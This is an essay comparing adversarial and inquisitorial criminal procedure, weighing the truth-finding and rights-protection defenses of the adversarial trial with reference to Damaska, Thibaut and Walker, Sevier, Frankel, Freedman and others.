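# Does the Adversarial Legal Process Find Truth and Protect Rights? The Two Defenses and the Evidence for Them

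## The adversarial process and the two defenses of it

Most criminal courts work in one of two ways. In an adversarial process, opposed parties gather evidence and present it, with their arguments, to a judge or jury who mostly listens. In an inquisitorial process, a judge or another neutral official leads the gathering of evidence and the questioning of witnesses. England, the United States and other countries whose law descends from England's (the common-law countries) use the adversarial process. Germany, France and most of continental Europe have inquisitorial roots. The word "inquisitorial" is used here in its neutral sense, though American lawyers often use it to suggest coerced confessions and unlimited detention, a picture that the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaska calls overdrawn in the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* (2018).

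People who defend the adversarial process usually give one of two reasons. The truth-finding defense is the claim that opposed partisan presentations lead to more accurate findings than neutral inquiry does. The rights-protection defense is the claim that partisan representation protects the dignity and rights of the person represented, and that this protection justifies it regardless of its effect on accuracy. Lawyers often conflate the two defenses, but each needs different evidence, and either could be true while the other is false.

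### One tavern fight, two trials

Suppose two men quarrel in a tavern. One swings at the other, who hits him with a bottle and puts him in the hospital. Prosecutors charge the man with the bottle, and he pleads self-defense. The barmaid saw most of the fight, the injured man's friend saw all of it, and the defendant's brother was sitting at the table. A taxi driver watched the end through the window and has told nobody. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes a similar brawl, which American psychologists had used as the test case in a laboratory experiment. They gave their mock judges two possible legal standards, which allowed a person to use either as much force as he himself thought necessary or only as much as a reasonable person would think necessary.

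In an American court the two sides build separate cases. The police and the prosecutor interview the barmaid and the friend. The defense lawyer runs a second investigation, which the American bar's standards require even if the client has admitted guilt to the lawyer, as Freedman (1998) points out in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. The client may be wrong about his legal position. In a self-defense case, for example, a man who says "I did it" may have acted lawfully. The defense has the strongest motive to look for the taxi driver if his testimony would help the defendant. If neither side finds him, or each fears what he might add, the jury never learns that he exists. Each lawyer also goes over the testimony with friendly witnesses before the trial. On the Continent, according to Damaska, that practice comes close to a criminal offense.

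At trial the prosecutor calls the friend and takes him through his story in short questions. This is direct examination, the questioning of a witness by the side that called him. Under Rule 611 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the prosecutor should generally avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("He had already turned away, hadn't he?"). The defense lawyer then questions the friend in cross-examination, where leading questions are ordinarily allowed. She gets him to agree that he had drunk five beers and that a pillar stood between him and the fight. She must keep to the subjects of the direct examination and to matters affecting his credibility, unless the judge allows more. In redirect examination, the prosecutor questions the friend again to repair the damage and brings out that the pillar is narrow and that the friend had stepped around it. Once the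 prosecution has finished, the defense calls the brother, and perhaps the defendant, and the roles reverse.

When a trial begins, the jurors know nothing about the dispute and the judge knows little more. Under Rule 614 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge may call witnesses and question them herself, but she can hardly ask good questions about a case she does not know, and an appeals court may reverse the judgment if she interferes too much. A criminal defendant may decline to testify. The jury gives no reasons for its verdict.

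If the tavern were in Germany, the police would question the people they could find and send their records to the public prosecutor. Section 160 of Germany's *Criminal Procedure Code* requires the prosecutor to look for facts that clear the suspect as well as facts that incriminate him, so he has a formal duty to look for the taxi driver whichever side the driver's evidence might help. The results go into a single case file, which continental lawyers call the dossier. Defense counsel may read it, although the prosecutor can withhold parts until the investigation ends. The prosecutor then sends the file to the court with the indictment, so the presiding judge can come to the trial knowing what the barmaid and the friend told the police.

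She begins by telling the defendant that he need not answer, and then questions him. Next come the witnesses, who are the court's witnesses rather than either side's. The friend tells his story in his own words with few interruptions, and the judge then questions him. The prosecutor and defense counsel ask their questions last, when "only a few informational crumbs" remain, in Damaska's phrase. The brother may refuse to testify, a privilege German law gives to relatives. After the evidence, each side argues its view of the case. The court later explains its judgment in writing so that a higher court can check the reasoning.

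The defendant has a right to silence in both courtrooms, but he first has to decide whether to speak at different points in the trial. The American defendant can hear the whole prosecution case before he decides. In Germany the judge asks him before any witness has testified. If he stays silent then, he can still speak later. The judge should normally ask him after each piece of evidence whether he has anything to add, and he may make a final statement before the court retires.

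Section 244 of the German code also requires the court to take evidence, on its own initiative, on every fact that matters to the decision. In *Is the Criminal Process About Truth?*, the German law professor Weigend (2003) gives the example of a defendant with a mental illness. The defendant may want to hide it because of the stigma, and the prosecutor may not want to raise it because it could lead to an acquittal. An adversarial court would then normally not consider the illness, but a German court must look into the defendant's mental state even if neither side wants it to.

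Real systems mix the two patterns. A German defendant who faces a serious charge must have defense counsel, a partisan who can ask the court to hear further evidence. The court may refuse only on listed grounds. The German code also provides for examination by the parties, with cross-examination, if prosecution and defense both request it, though Damaska reported in 1975 that nobody used the provision. Italy went further in its 1989 code, under which the parties present the evidence at trial and the court is supposed to decide without the investigators' file. But Weigend notes that Italian judges have read the exceptions broadly, and more and more of the file has come back into evidence. American judges sometimes question witnesses. Most American criminal cases never reach a contested trial, because the defendant pleads guilty after bargaining with the prosecutor, so cross-examination directly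 affects only a minority of cases.

### The truth-finding defense

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from truth runs as follows.

1. People with a stake in the outcome search harder for evidence than a neutral official does.
2. Each side has the motive and the means, above all cross-examination, to expose errors and lies in the other side's evidence.
3. A judge who runs the inquiry has to form a theory of the case early and then tends to favor whatever fits it. A judge who only listens can keep an open mind until she has heard both sides.
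4. Therefore opposed partisan presentations lead to more accurate findings than neutral inquiry.

Even some sympathizers of the continental method partly accept the claim about the open mind, which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made famous. Damaska accepts that a judge who has read the file will have formed hypotheses and will take in confirming testimony more readily than conflicting testimony. Judges usually know about this danger, and knowing about it reduces it but doesn't remove it. In the tavern case, a judge who first read the friend's account may hear the barmaid's vaguer one as support for it.

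Cross-examination is harder to assess. The premise holds only if cross-examination hurts false testimony more than true testimony. The friend in the tavern may have seen everything clearly, yet ten minutes of skilled questioning could make it seem that the friend was drunk or that a pillar blocked their view. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth," but his praise isn't evidence that it meets this condition.

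Even if partisans search harder, they search for what helps them and have no reason to hand over the rest. Weigend argues that two one-sided searches add up to a full picture only if each side holds part of the truth, has a real interest in bringing it out, and has an equal chance to persuade. He thinks criminal cases often fail all three conditions. If the prosecution's account of events is correct, the defense can contribute only confusion. A guilty defendant wants the facts to stay hidden. And an overworked public defender does not have the state's investigators, so equality of arms, the condition that both sides have comparable means to investigate and argue, exists mostly in theory. Damaska guessed that the nonadversarial process delivers somewhat more information in total, and that this information may be less reliable, but reasoning alone cannot settle the question.

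### The rights-protection defense

The other argument starts from the position of the accused.

1. A criminal court can condemn a person and take away his liberty by a decision that binds him whether or not he agrees.
2. The state must treat anyone who faces such a decision as a participant with a case of his own, and not merely as an object of its policies.
3. Most people cannot make use of their rights without a lawyer whose loyalty runs to them and not to the state.
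4. These claims belong to the guilty as well as the innocent, and they hold even where honoring them costs some accuracy.
5. Therefore the state owes every such person a loyal representative and a hearing.

Freedman, an American scholar of legal ethics, supports the premise about loyalty with examples of courts where defense lawyers lacked it. One example is the Chinese trial of the "Gang of Four," where Ma Rongjie represented Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. The defense lawyers called no witnesses, cross-examined none and never met their clients. Ma saw no need to, because he believed the police and prosecutors had worked on the case for a long time and had already thrown out any untrue evidence.

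The story is chilling, and it is a strong argument for loyal counsel. It is less clearly an argument for the adversarial process, because the German defendant in the tavern case has loyal counsel too. Freedman obscures this difference by defining the American adversary system as "a core of basic rights," among them counsel, jury trial, confrontation of witnesses and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under that definition, the system protects rights almost by stipulation. Many of these rights, including counsel, silence and the chance to question witnesses, also exist in countries where the judge leads the questioning.

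The dignity argument for loyal counsel supports party control of the evidence only if dignity also requires letting people run their own cases. The defendant with the mental illness is a test of that claim. An adversarial court lets him keep his illness to himself and take the consequences, while a German court overrides him to get the facts right. Someone who thinks the choice should be his has a reason to prefer the adversarial process as such, but someone who thinks no court should convict a man who may have been insane has a reason to reject it, at least on this point.

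Freedman also makes claims about accuracy rather than rights. He retells a case in which four acquittals led a local police force to stop relying on one officer's word alone in drug cases and to back it up with hidden transmitters and marked money. If zealous defense lawyers often have that effect, this strengthens the truth-finding defense of the adversarial process, but the argument from rights does not depend on it.

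### Accuracy, error distribution and perceived fairness

Researchers who compare procedures measure at least three different things, and a procedure can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy is the share of findings that match what happened, but this is harder to judge for some findings than for others. Damaska distinguishes outward facts, such as who swung first, from inward ones, such as what the defendant believed about the danger, and both from legal evaluation, such as whether using the bottle was more force than a reasonable person would have thought necessary. A film of the fight could settle who swung first but not whether the force was reasonable, because a "correct" answer to that question means only one that fits the law.

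Error distribution is how mistakes divide between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, as distinct from how many mistakes there are. Damaska also used this distinction to criticize the psychologists' tavern experiment. Invented figures for 100 defendants, 80 guilty and 20 innocent, illustrate the difference.

| Outcome | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and convicted | 60 | 74 |
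| Guilty but acquitted | 20 | 6 |
| Innocent and acquitted | 19 | 16 |
| Innocent but convicted | 1 | 4 |
| **Total mistakes** | **21** | **10** |

Procedure A convicts one innocent person where Procedure B convicts four, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes overall. The choice between them depends on how much worse it is to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. A convicts three fewer innocent people but acquits fourteen more guilty ones, so it is better for anyone who considers a wrongful conviction more than 14/3, or about 4.7, times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer, would have chosen A. Neither column describes a real country, but Damaska observes in *Adversary System* that high barriers to conviction can lower accuracy across all cases in this way,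 and that defenders of the adversarial process often deny the tension. Those who admit it justify the process by the value they place on protecting the innocent, and so no longer rely on the truth-finding defense.

Perceived fairness is how the people involved judge the procedure and whether they accept its result. The man with the bottle may feel that a court heard him out but got the facts wrong, or that it got the facts right but treated him with contempt. His opinion also does not prove that the court respected his rights, since people can feel well treated by a court that has denied them a right they did not know they had. The public may judge fairness on different grounds than he does. Weigend believes that people will accept a judgment as just only if they see an honest effort to find the truth behind it, even though most know that the effort may fail.

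## Whether trials exist to find the truth or to settle disputes

How much accuracy matters, compared with perceived fairness, depends on what a trial is for. If a court exists to establish what happened, a procedure that often gets the facts wrong is a bad one, however much people like it. But if its purpose is to end disputes in a way the parties and their neighbors can live with, a wrong finding is not by itself a failure, and the main evidence of how well the procedure works is what the people involved think of it. Researchers are divided in the same way. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, describe scholars who count erroneous verdicts and unjust punishments, and social scientists who study how people perceive the courts. The American judge Marvin Frankel assumed that trials exist to find the truth, and complained that trials in his country rank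 it too low.

### Thibaut and Walker's theory of procedure

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker did not take the purpose of trials for granted. They published *A Theory of Procedure* in 1978, after a decade in which American scientists and officials had argued about setting up a "science court" to rule on the disputed facts behind public policy. The Ford administration appointed a task force on the idea, but nobody ever ran a test case. Thibaut and Walker asked the more general question of what kind of procedure suits what kind of dispute. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reconstructs their answer step by step.

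They begin by distinguishing truth, which means getting the facts right, from justice, which means a fair division of whatever the parties are fighting over, reached in a fair way. Which aim dominates depends on how the parties' interests are connected. In what they call a cognitive conflict, everyone gains from the right answer and loses from the wrong one. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will hold, for example, both want to know if it will. In a conflict of interest, one side's gain is the other's loss. If two heirs claim the same house, no finding will satisfy both.

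They then classify procedures by who controls them. Process control is control over what evidence and argument the decision-maker hears, and decision control is control over the outcome. Adversarial and inquisitorial courts both keep decision control, but an adversarial court leaves most process control to the parties.

Thibaut and Walker then match procedures to disputes. They recommend that a neutral official control the inquiry in a cognitive conflict, because she can follow a single plan for collecting information and is less likely to miss something important or lose track of what she has. A fair division depends on circumstances that the parties know best, so in disputes of that kind the parties should control the evidence and can present those circumstances in full. Their self-interest may bias what they present, but Thibaut and Walker accept this risk, partly because their own experiments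 on process control suggested that people find such procedures fairer. For the rare dispute that is both kinds at once, they propose a neutral inquiry into the facts followed by a separate procedure for deciding who gets what.

In the last and boldest step of their argument, Thibaut and Walker classified all ordinary litigation as conflicts of interest, even a criminal trial in which the only question is who did it, because the prosecutor and the defendant want incompatible outcomes. They argued that scientists keep relying on the facts they find, whereas a court's findings generally have no further use once the court has divided the gains and losses.

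Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial procedure for courts, but not as a general method of finding the truth. Where truth was the main aim, they recommended neutral inquiry, so citing their 1978 theory in support of the truth-finding defense reverses what they argued.

Their treatment of criminal cases is hard to accept. A prosecutor and a guilty defendant want incompatible outcomes, but a prosecutor who wants to convict the person who committed the crime and a defendant who is innocent would both gain from a correct verdict. A finding of guilt also remains useful after the trial ends. The police stop looking for anyone else, and employers and later judges rely on the conviction for years.

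### Sevier's revision

Sevier keeps the link between disputes and procedures but drops the claim that all legal cases are alike. He arranges cases on a scale of "relationality," which is roughly how far a decision depends on comparing someone's conduct with what other people would have done. Deciding who attacked a victim is low on the scale, while deciding whether a driver took reasonable care is high because the court has to compare him with an imagined ordinary person. Sevier expected the public to see cases low on the scale as about truth and those high on it as about justice.

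He tested this on American volunteers recruited online. In his first experiment, 300 people read about a driver who had badly injured a child on a dark, rainy night. Half read that the defendant denied being the driver, and half that he admitted driving but denied carelessness. In each half, some read about the stage that decides liability and others about the stage that sets the punishment or compensation. All the participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far the proceeding aimed at truth and how far it aimed at justice.

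| What people read about | Truth as the aim | Justice as the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over who was driving | 5.10 | 5.12 |
| Dispute over whether the driver was careful | 4.51 | 5.46 |
| Deciding liability | 5.46 | 4.91 |
| Deciding punishment or compensation | 4.14 | 5.69 |

The differences are in the direction Sevier predicted, but he overstates them when he writes that the public sees "whodunit" cases as far more concerned with truth than with justice. Averaged over both stages, people who read about the driver's identity rated the two aims almost equally. The stage of the trial affected the ratings more than the type of case did.

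In a second experiment, 198 people read about a woman suing a drug company in a court where either the parties (adversarial) or the judge (inquisitorial) controlled the witnesses. They expected somewhat more truth from the inquisitorial court (5.13 against 4.62) and much more justice from the adversarial one (5.08 against 3.67). Part of the justice gap may come from Sevier's description of the inquisitorial court, where the judge let the parties ask only minor clarifying questions, less than a German court allows. Despite these differences, people were equally willing to accept the two courts as legitimate (average ratings of 4.97 and 4.98).

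In the third experiment, 339 people considered both versions of the driving case and said which procedure they preferred for each. When the dispute was about care, 67 percent chose the adversarial procedure. When it was about identity, 55 percent chose the inquisitorial one, but the average strength of preference did not differ significantly from neutral. Sevier concludes that courts gain legitimacy when the procedure fits the dispute, and that trials about identity should have room for inquisitorial methods. His data support a more modest conclusion, that Americans strongly prefer party control when the question is whether someone behaved reasonably and are roughly divided when the question is who did it. Because he measured beliefs about procedures, his results can't show that a judge who questions the witnesses herself finds more truth.

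### Two kinds of state and two kinds of justice

Damaska's *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986) traces the disagreement over the purpose of trials to a disagreement over the purpose of government. What he calls a reactive state only maintains a framework in which citizens pursue their own goals. Its courts have nothing to do until two people quarrel, so a trial naturally takes the form of a contest between them. If both accept a fact, the judge has no reason to question it. An activist state has a program for how people should live, and its courts help carry it out, so a trial naturally takes the form of an official inquiry. Officials need the true facts because a policy goes wrong when they apply it to the wrong person, and the parties cannot bind them by agreeing on something false.

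Damaška treats these as ideal types and combines them with a second distinction, between officials who form a hierarchy and officials who work roughly as equals. This gives four combinations, which real countries mix. *My Debt to Mirijan Damaška*, a tribute, credits the framework with identifying the tensions that arise as Anglo-American legal systems move from a reactive state toward a more activist one. Criminal law is an obvious place to look for such tensions. A state that forbids assault is pursuing a policy, yet an American prosecutor can bargain over an assault charge much as a company bargains over an unpaid bill.

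The typology explains why thoughtful people disagree about how much accuracy matters, but it doesn't establish who is right. Someone who wants the state to leave people alone in most matters may still want it to be sure of the facts before imprisoning anyone.

### Verdicts as statements about what happened

The American evidence scholar Charles Nesson took a position between the two aims. In *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), he argued that the public must be able to accept a verdict as a statement about what happened, not merely about the evidence the jury heard. People learn not to kill when they take a conviction to mean that the defendant killed someone, but if they take it to mean only that the evidence against him was strong enough, they learn at best not to leave evidence.

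Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* retells an earlier puzzle of Nesson's. Twenty-five prisoners are in an enclosed yard. Twenty-four of them murder a guard together while the other hides in a shed. Prosecutors charge one of the twenty-five and know nothing else about him. There is a 96 percent chance that he is guilty, yet most people balk at convicting him. On Nesson's account, the problem is that everyone would recognize the verdict as a bet. If a witness swore that she saw this man strike the guard, the public could take a conviction as a statement about him, even if witnesses like her were wrong more than 4 percent of the time.

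This account describes a real feature of verdicts, but aiming for acceptability is dangerous because a court can make its verdicts more acceptable either by making them more accurate or by making its mistakes harder to see. Juries that give no reasons and appeals courts that are reluctant to reopen old cases both help the public keep believing a verdict, whether or not it is true.

### The truth-first reply

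Other writers hold that no settlement is just unless the findings behind it are true. The philosophers Alvin Goldman, in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), and Larry Laudan, in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), judge legal procedures primarily by how well they reach true findings, without denying that courts serve other values. Tuzet argues in *Arguing on Facts* (2013) that true findings are a necessary condition of a just decision, in civil and criminal cases alike. A legal rule has the form "if someone has done this, that shall follow," so a judge who wrongly finds that someone has done it applies the rule to a situation it does not cover. True findings are not sufficient, because the rule itself may be unjust.

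Tuzet also answers people who point out that lawyers want to win and don't care about truth. He replies that the judge has a different job, which she cannot do justly on false premises.

The legal theorist Jordi Ferrer raises a more serious objection. He argues that "it is proven that he did it" means only that there is enough evidence that he did it, so a conviction can be legally correct and factually false. Tuzet replies that nobody can sensibly say "I have proof that he did it, but he didn't," and that a court that convicts an innocent person has only treated the charge as proven. Ferrer's definition seems right for deciding whether to blame the judge, who can do no better than follow the evidence, but it is a poor guide to whether the trial achieved its purpose. When the real burglar confesses, people want the innocent man released, however strong the evidence against him looked.

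Scholars who agree that trials aim at truth still disagree about which procedure to use. Tuzet thinks that fallible people need adversarial methods such as cross-examination. Weigend also considers truth indispensable, but he believes that the Anglo-American trial produces only what lawyers call "procedural truth," an artificial set of facts limited to what the parties managed to present.

### Three test cases

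Suppose a bakery buys an oven under a contract that lets it cancel if the oven arrives after May 1. The oven arrives on May 3 and works badly. The bakery sues for the cost of repairs, and both sides tell the court that the oven was delivered on April 30. If the bakery knew the real date and preferred to keep the oven, it waived a right it was free to waive, and it is hard to see any injustice. The judgment still fails Tuzet's condition, read strictly, which suggests that the condition is too strict for rights that people may waive. But if the bakery had misread the delivery note, it lost the right to cancel because of a mistake and has a real complaint. An insurer that had to pay because of the false date would have a complaint in either case, since it never agreed to that date.

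The public may also lose when parties avoid fact-finding altogether. Laura Macklin, writing in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change*, warns that people who promote settlement are likely to give up too much judicial fact-finding. Courts give general legal principles a specific meaning by applying them to the facts of particular cases. Agreeing on a delivery date hardly affects that work, but keeping a whole class of disputes out of court would.

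Guilty pleas are a much bigger problem for the dispute-settling view. Suppose a woman has spent two months in jail awaiting trial for a theft she did not commit. She can plead guilty and go home today, or wait four more months and risk a two-year sentence. If she pleads guilty, no dispute remains, because the prosecutor is content and she prefers the plea to the alternative. The public will probably accept the conviction as a true statement about her, so it also passes Nesson's test, even though she is innocent and the thief is free.

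A defender of settlement can answer that the innocent woman pleaded guilty under pressure and that a coerced agreement settles nothing. But a guilty woman may have accepted the same offer under the same pressure. Someone who objects to all such bargains can object to both pleas, but has to mention the first woman's innocence to explain why hers is worse. Under Weigend's principle, the state may punish only people who are in fact guilty, because punishment is society's most severe expression of moral blame. *Unsafe Verdicts* (Risinger, 2004) likewise proposes reforms to recognize the special moral position of claims of factual innocence. The parties to a contract can agree to disregard the truth about a delivery because the rights at stake are theirs, but a prosecutor and a defendant cannot make an innocent person deserve punishment by agreeing to it.

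In a paternity claim, a mother asks a court to order a man to support her child, and he denies being the father. Thibaut and Walker's main category fits the dispute over money, since every dollar she gains he loses. It fits the question of fatherhood badly, because a genetic test can answer it and the child has an interest in the answer, for medical reasons among others, whoever wins. If the adults agreed on a false answer to save trouble, they would be settling a question that was not theirs alone. The two-stage procedure that Thibaut and Walker reserved for rare cases seems natural here. A neutral laboratory establishes who the father is, and the parents then argue about how much he should pay.

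Some legal systems complicate this by presuming that a mother's husband is the father and limiting the time for challenging that presumption. A court may then refuse to hear good evidence that another man is the biological father. Such a rule seems to put settling disputes ahead of finding the truth, but it can also reflect a choice about which facts should determine fatherhood. If the law makes fatherhood depend on marriage, the court still has to determine correctly whether the man was married to the mother. Tuzet's argument applies to whatever facts the law makes relevant, but it doesn't help a legislature decide whether those facts should be about genes or families.

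## The argument that opposed advocates find the truth, and its critics

If a just decision requires true findings, defenders of the adversarial process need a reason to think the process produces them. Most rely on two American authorities, a 1958 report on the duties of lawyers and a passage in John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence.

### The sources of the argument

Lon Fuller wrote the report with John Randall, a practicing lawyer, for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools. They consider a judge who has to conduct a hearing without advocates. She needs a tentative theory of the case early on to tell which testimony matters. The theory then becomes fixed without her noticing. Evidence that fits it makes a strong impression, and she pays less attention to evidence against it. This can start with a conscientious wish to put the material in order,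 so Fuller and Randall do not blame laziness or prejudice. Their remedy is to have two lawyers present opposing interpretations, so that both stay open until the judge has heard everything. Fuller made the same point in his essay *The Adversary System*, warning against judging "too swiftly in terms of the familiar" what one does not yet fully know.

This supports the premise that a judge who only listens keeps a more open mind. On the search for evidence, Fuller and Randall also argue that a judge without advocates would have to build the best case for each side herself. To do that well, she would have to identify with each party in turn and then distrust the results of her own best efforts. They doubt that one person can do both.

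Wigmore's praise of cross-examination supports a different premise, that each side can expose the other's errors and lies. American judges have quoted his line about the "greatest legal engine" in hundreds of decisions since 1908. As *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) points out, Wigmore went on to warn that a lawyer can "make the truth appear like falsehood," and he admitted that lawyers seldom ask why cross-examination works. The legal historian John Langbein called the praise "nothing more than an article of faith."

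### What partisans do with the evidence they find

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, contrasted a "fight" theory of trials with a "truth" theory in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He conceded that partisan lawyers sometimes turn up evidence that a dispassionate inquiry would miss, but he objected to how they treat evidence that hurts them. *Cross-Examining the Truthful Witness* (Lawry, 1996) collects some of his examples. A lawyer fires rapid questions at an honest but overcautious witness, provokes an irritable one into showing his temper, or tempts a vain one to exaggerate. Frank found such techniques in manuals by respected trial lawyers. He compared the whole method to throwing pepper in the eyes of a surgeon during an operation, and he wanted the government to take more responsibility for getting important evidence into court.

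Freedman objects to the talk of battle. He says people with grievances go to lawyers as an alternative to fighting, and he cites a newspaper report that accident victims in Japan, where lawyers were scarce, hired gangsters to collect their damages. He may be right, but this is a reason to have courts and lawyers of some kind, and it doesn't answer Frank's point about the overcautious witness.

Marvin Frankel came to a similar view through his nine years as a federal trial judge. In *The Search for Truth* (1975), he argued that an advocate's job is to win without breaking the law. If one side says that the traffic light was red and the other that it was green, one of them is wrong, and a lawyer is working to make the court believe the wrong account. An advocate therefore serves the truth not much more than half the time, and then only by coincidence.

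Frankel thought most lawyers avoid knowingly presenting lies by taking care not to know too much. A lawyer may prefer not to listen to the client's recordings of a vital conversation, or may stop questioning just before the awkward answer. The court can't easily correct for this, because it almost never learns what the parties left out. None of this contradicts the premise that partisans search harder for evidence.

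Frankel also observed that people who look for facts in history, geography or medicine don't copy the courtroom. Defenders of the adversarial process often answer with the example of science, where rival researchers attack each other's claims and accept those that survive. The legal philosopher David Luban argues in *The adversary system excuse* (2007) that this analogy fails because scientists do not suppress data or discredit observations they know to be sound. A chemist who hid readings that contradicted her theory would be guilty of misconduct, but a lawyer's profession may require her to keep back a damaging letter that the other side has not requested.

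Rivalry among scientists is useful even though they sometimes withhold results. But withholding results violates scientific norms, and rivals can check a finding by repeating the experiment, which is impossible with a past event such as a robbery. *Adversaries and Experts* (Peñalver, 2026) traces the difference to medicine embracing the Scientific Revolution while law stayed tied to its medieval roots, and recommends bringing more evidence-based reasoning into the adversarial process. At most, the comparison with science supports using opposed advocates who also have to disclose what they know.

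Frankel proposed something close to that. His draft rule would have required a lawyer to tell the court and the other side about relevant evidence and witnesses she did not plan to use. She would also have had to prevent or report untrue statements and misleading omissions by her client or witnesses, and question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth. The only exception was for legally privileged information, such as what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. Frankel borrowed some of the wording from the rule against securities fraud, reasoning that lawyers could meet a standard they already expected of their business clients. He admitted that the plan might be "visionary or outrageous, or both." He also asked why a client would pay for a lawyer whose loyalty is divided between the client and the truth.

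### Cross-examining a witness who is right

Freedman had already defended the conduct that this rule would forbid. In a 1966 article on criminal defense lawyers, he argued that a lawyer may discredit a witness she knows is telling the truth. That position and his answers to two other questions led several judges to propose suspending or disbarring him.

His example concerns a man falsely accused of a street robbery at eleven at night. The man first tells his lawyer that he was nowhere near the scene. After she persuades him to trust her, he admits that he was a block away at five to eleven, walking in the other direction. At the trial, the victim sincerely but wrongly identifies him as the robber. Then an elderly woman, nervous and wearing glasses, testifies that she saw him a block from the scene at five to eleven. The lawyer knows this is true, but it makes the victim's mistaken identification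 look correct. The defendant can't safely testify to explain himself, because the prosecutor could then use his criminal record against him. The lawyer can make the woman seem confused and half blind, and the jury may then doubt the whole prosecution case.

The client in Freedman's example is innocent. If the lawyer does this and the jury acquits, it reaches the right verdict because she discredited true evidence. But if the client had committed the robbery and told her so, she could ask the same questions with the same effect on the jury, and the acquittal would be wrongful.

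The example also shows how poorly cross-examination may deal with the most common kind of error. The lawyer needs to expose the victim's mistake, but the victim is sincere. According to *The Great Engine that Couldn't* (Epstein, 2007), cross-examination works best on witnesses who are lying or who know something they haven't said, and a mistaken eyewitness fits neither description. The lawyer could more easily discredit the nervous woman, even though her account is correct.

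Defenders can reply that one unfair cross-examination does not matter if the system as a whole corrects for it. Some correction happens during the trial through redirect examination, when the prosecutor can ask an eyewitness whether she was wearing her glasses that night and how close she stood to the street lamp. Fluet and Lanzi find in a formal model that allowing cross-examination without redirect tends to make decisions worse. But redirect depends on the witness having something useful to add. If she is simply frightened of lawyers, more questions from another lawyer may not help.

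Jurors can also allow for the fact that defense lawyers attack nearly everyone. How much this helps depends on how well cross-examination separates accurate testimony from mistaken testimony. Suppose that 80 of 100 witnesses are accurate and 20 are mistaken, and that cross-examination shakes 30 percent of the accurate ones and 60 percent of the mistaken ones. These figures are invented and are generous to Wigmore. Cross-examination then shakes 24 accurate witnesses and 12 mistaken ones. A juror who understood this would trust a shaken witness a little less than before, since two in three of them are still right. A juror who disbelieved every shaken witness would reject 24 accurate accounts along with the 12 mistaken ones.

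An old English case shows the system correcting itself, though partly by luck. In 1840 the valet François Courvoisier stood trial for murdering his employer, Lord William Russell. A constable testified truthfully that the dust on the neighboring roof was undisturbed, which meant no outsider had come that way. He also lied about whether he knew of a reward. According to Lawry, the defense barrister, Charles Phillips, exposed the lie so thoroughly that the presiding judge told the jury to believe nothing the constable had said. The cross-examination worked as Wigmore hoped, but it also deprived the jury of a true and important fact.

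Courvoisier then confessed to Phillips but insisted on being defended. A former employer appeared as a surprise witness. Courvoisier had left a parcel with her, and when she grew curious and opened it, she found silver from Russell's house. Phillips attacked her credibility too, suggesting that her hotel was a gaming house. The jury convicted Courvoisier anyway, but the other evidence might not have been enough if she had not opened the parcel.

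Freedman argues that adversarial defense improves accuracy beyond the single trial. Citing work by the law professor John Mitchell, he reports that juries acquitted defendants where investigators had failed to look for fingerprints. When investigators began to look, they dropped the case against a man whom a witness had tentatively identified as a robber, because the prints on the cash drawer weren't his. On this account, attacking an eyewitness, even a truthful one, pushes the police to find better evidence next time. Freedman also quotes the writer Jethro Lieberman, who argues that most defendants in American courts are guilty because independent defense lawyers make prosecutors reluctant to charge people they know to be innocent. The mechanism in the fingerprint story is plausible, but a few episodes can't show how often it operates. Lieberman himself says the benefit he describes is largely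 invisible, and a high share of guilty defendants could also come from careful prosecutors, including those with a German-style duty to look for evidence on both sides.

Freedman's best argument against a duty of candor is that it would discourage clients from telling their lawyers the truth. The man in his example would not have told his lawyer that he had been near the scene if he had not trusted her. If the admission had barred her from challenging the elderly woman, a better-advised client would have kept lying, and his lawyer would have attacked the same witness in the same way, believing the attack to be fair. The rule would have punished the client who was honest with his lawyer and done nothing for the witness. This is a serious problem for Frankel, whose rule protects the client's confidence but still forbids the cross-examination. The argument is weaker against his requirement to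 reveal independent evidence, such as a document or a third witness, that exists whether or not the client talks. In *Some Comments on Our Constitutionalized Adversary System by Monroe H. Freedman*, part of a later exchange, Frankel complains that Freedman keeps obscuring the central problem, which is factual truth in litigation.

Fuller and Randall condemned making a truthful witness look confused, so their 1958 report does not support this kind of cross-examination. In a passage that Lawry quotes, they wrote that an advocate "plays his role badly" when his desire to win leads him to "muddy the headwaters of decision." They argued for advocates who give the judge two clear views of the case. Lawry believes that American lawyers once held this ideal and have drifted from it, though they may never have lived up to it.

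### The judge who tests her own theory

The premise about the judge's open mind has held up better. Frankel criticized advocates, but he came to think that an American trial judge should mostly keep out of the questioning. The judge sees the case "from a peak of Olympian ignorance." She may expose something that one side is hiding without suspecting what the other side is hiding, or pursue an idea that both lawyers have already investigated and dropped. Jurors also read hints into her questions. Frankel contrasts himself with Charles Wyzanski, a judge he admired who had grown more active with age. In one trial for resisting an officer, Wyzanski made it plain to the jury that he thought the authorities had charged the wrong people. The jury could not agree, and at a later trial under another judge, the jury convicted.

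That story gives reason to worry about a judge who acts on her own theory when, like Frankel's judge, she has no file to read. Frankel's experience shows that a judge who occasionally interrupts an adversarial trial is likely to do it badly. He left open whether a judge who had prepared would do better.

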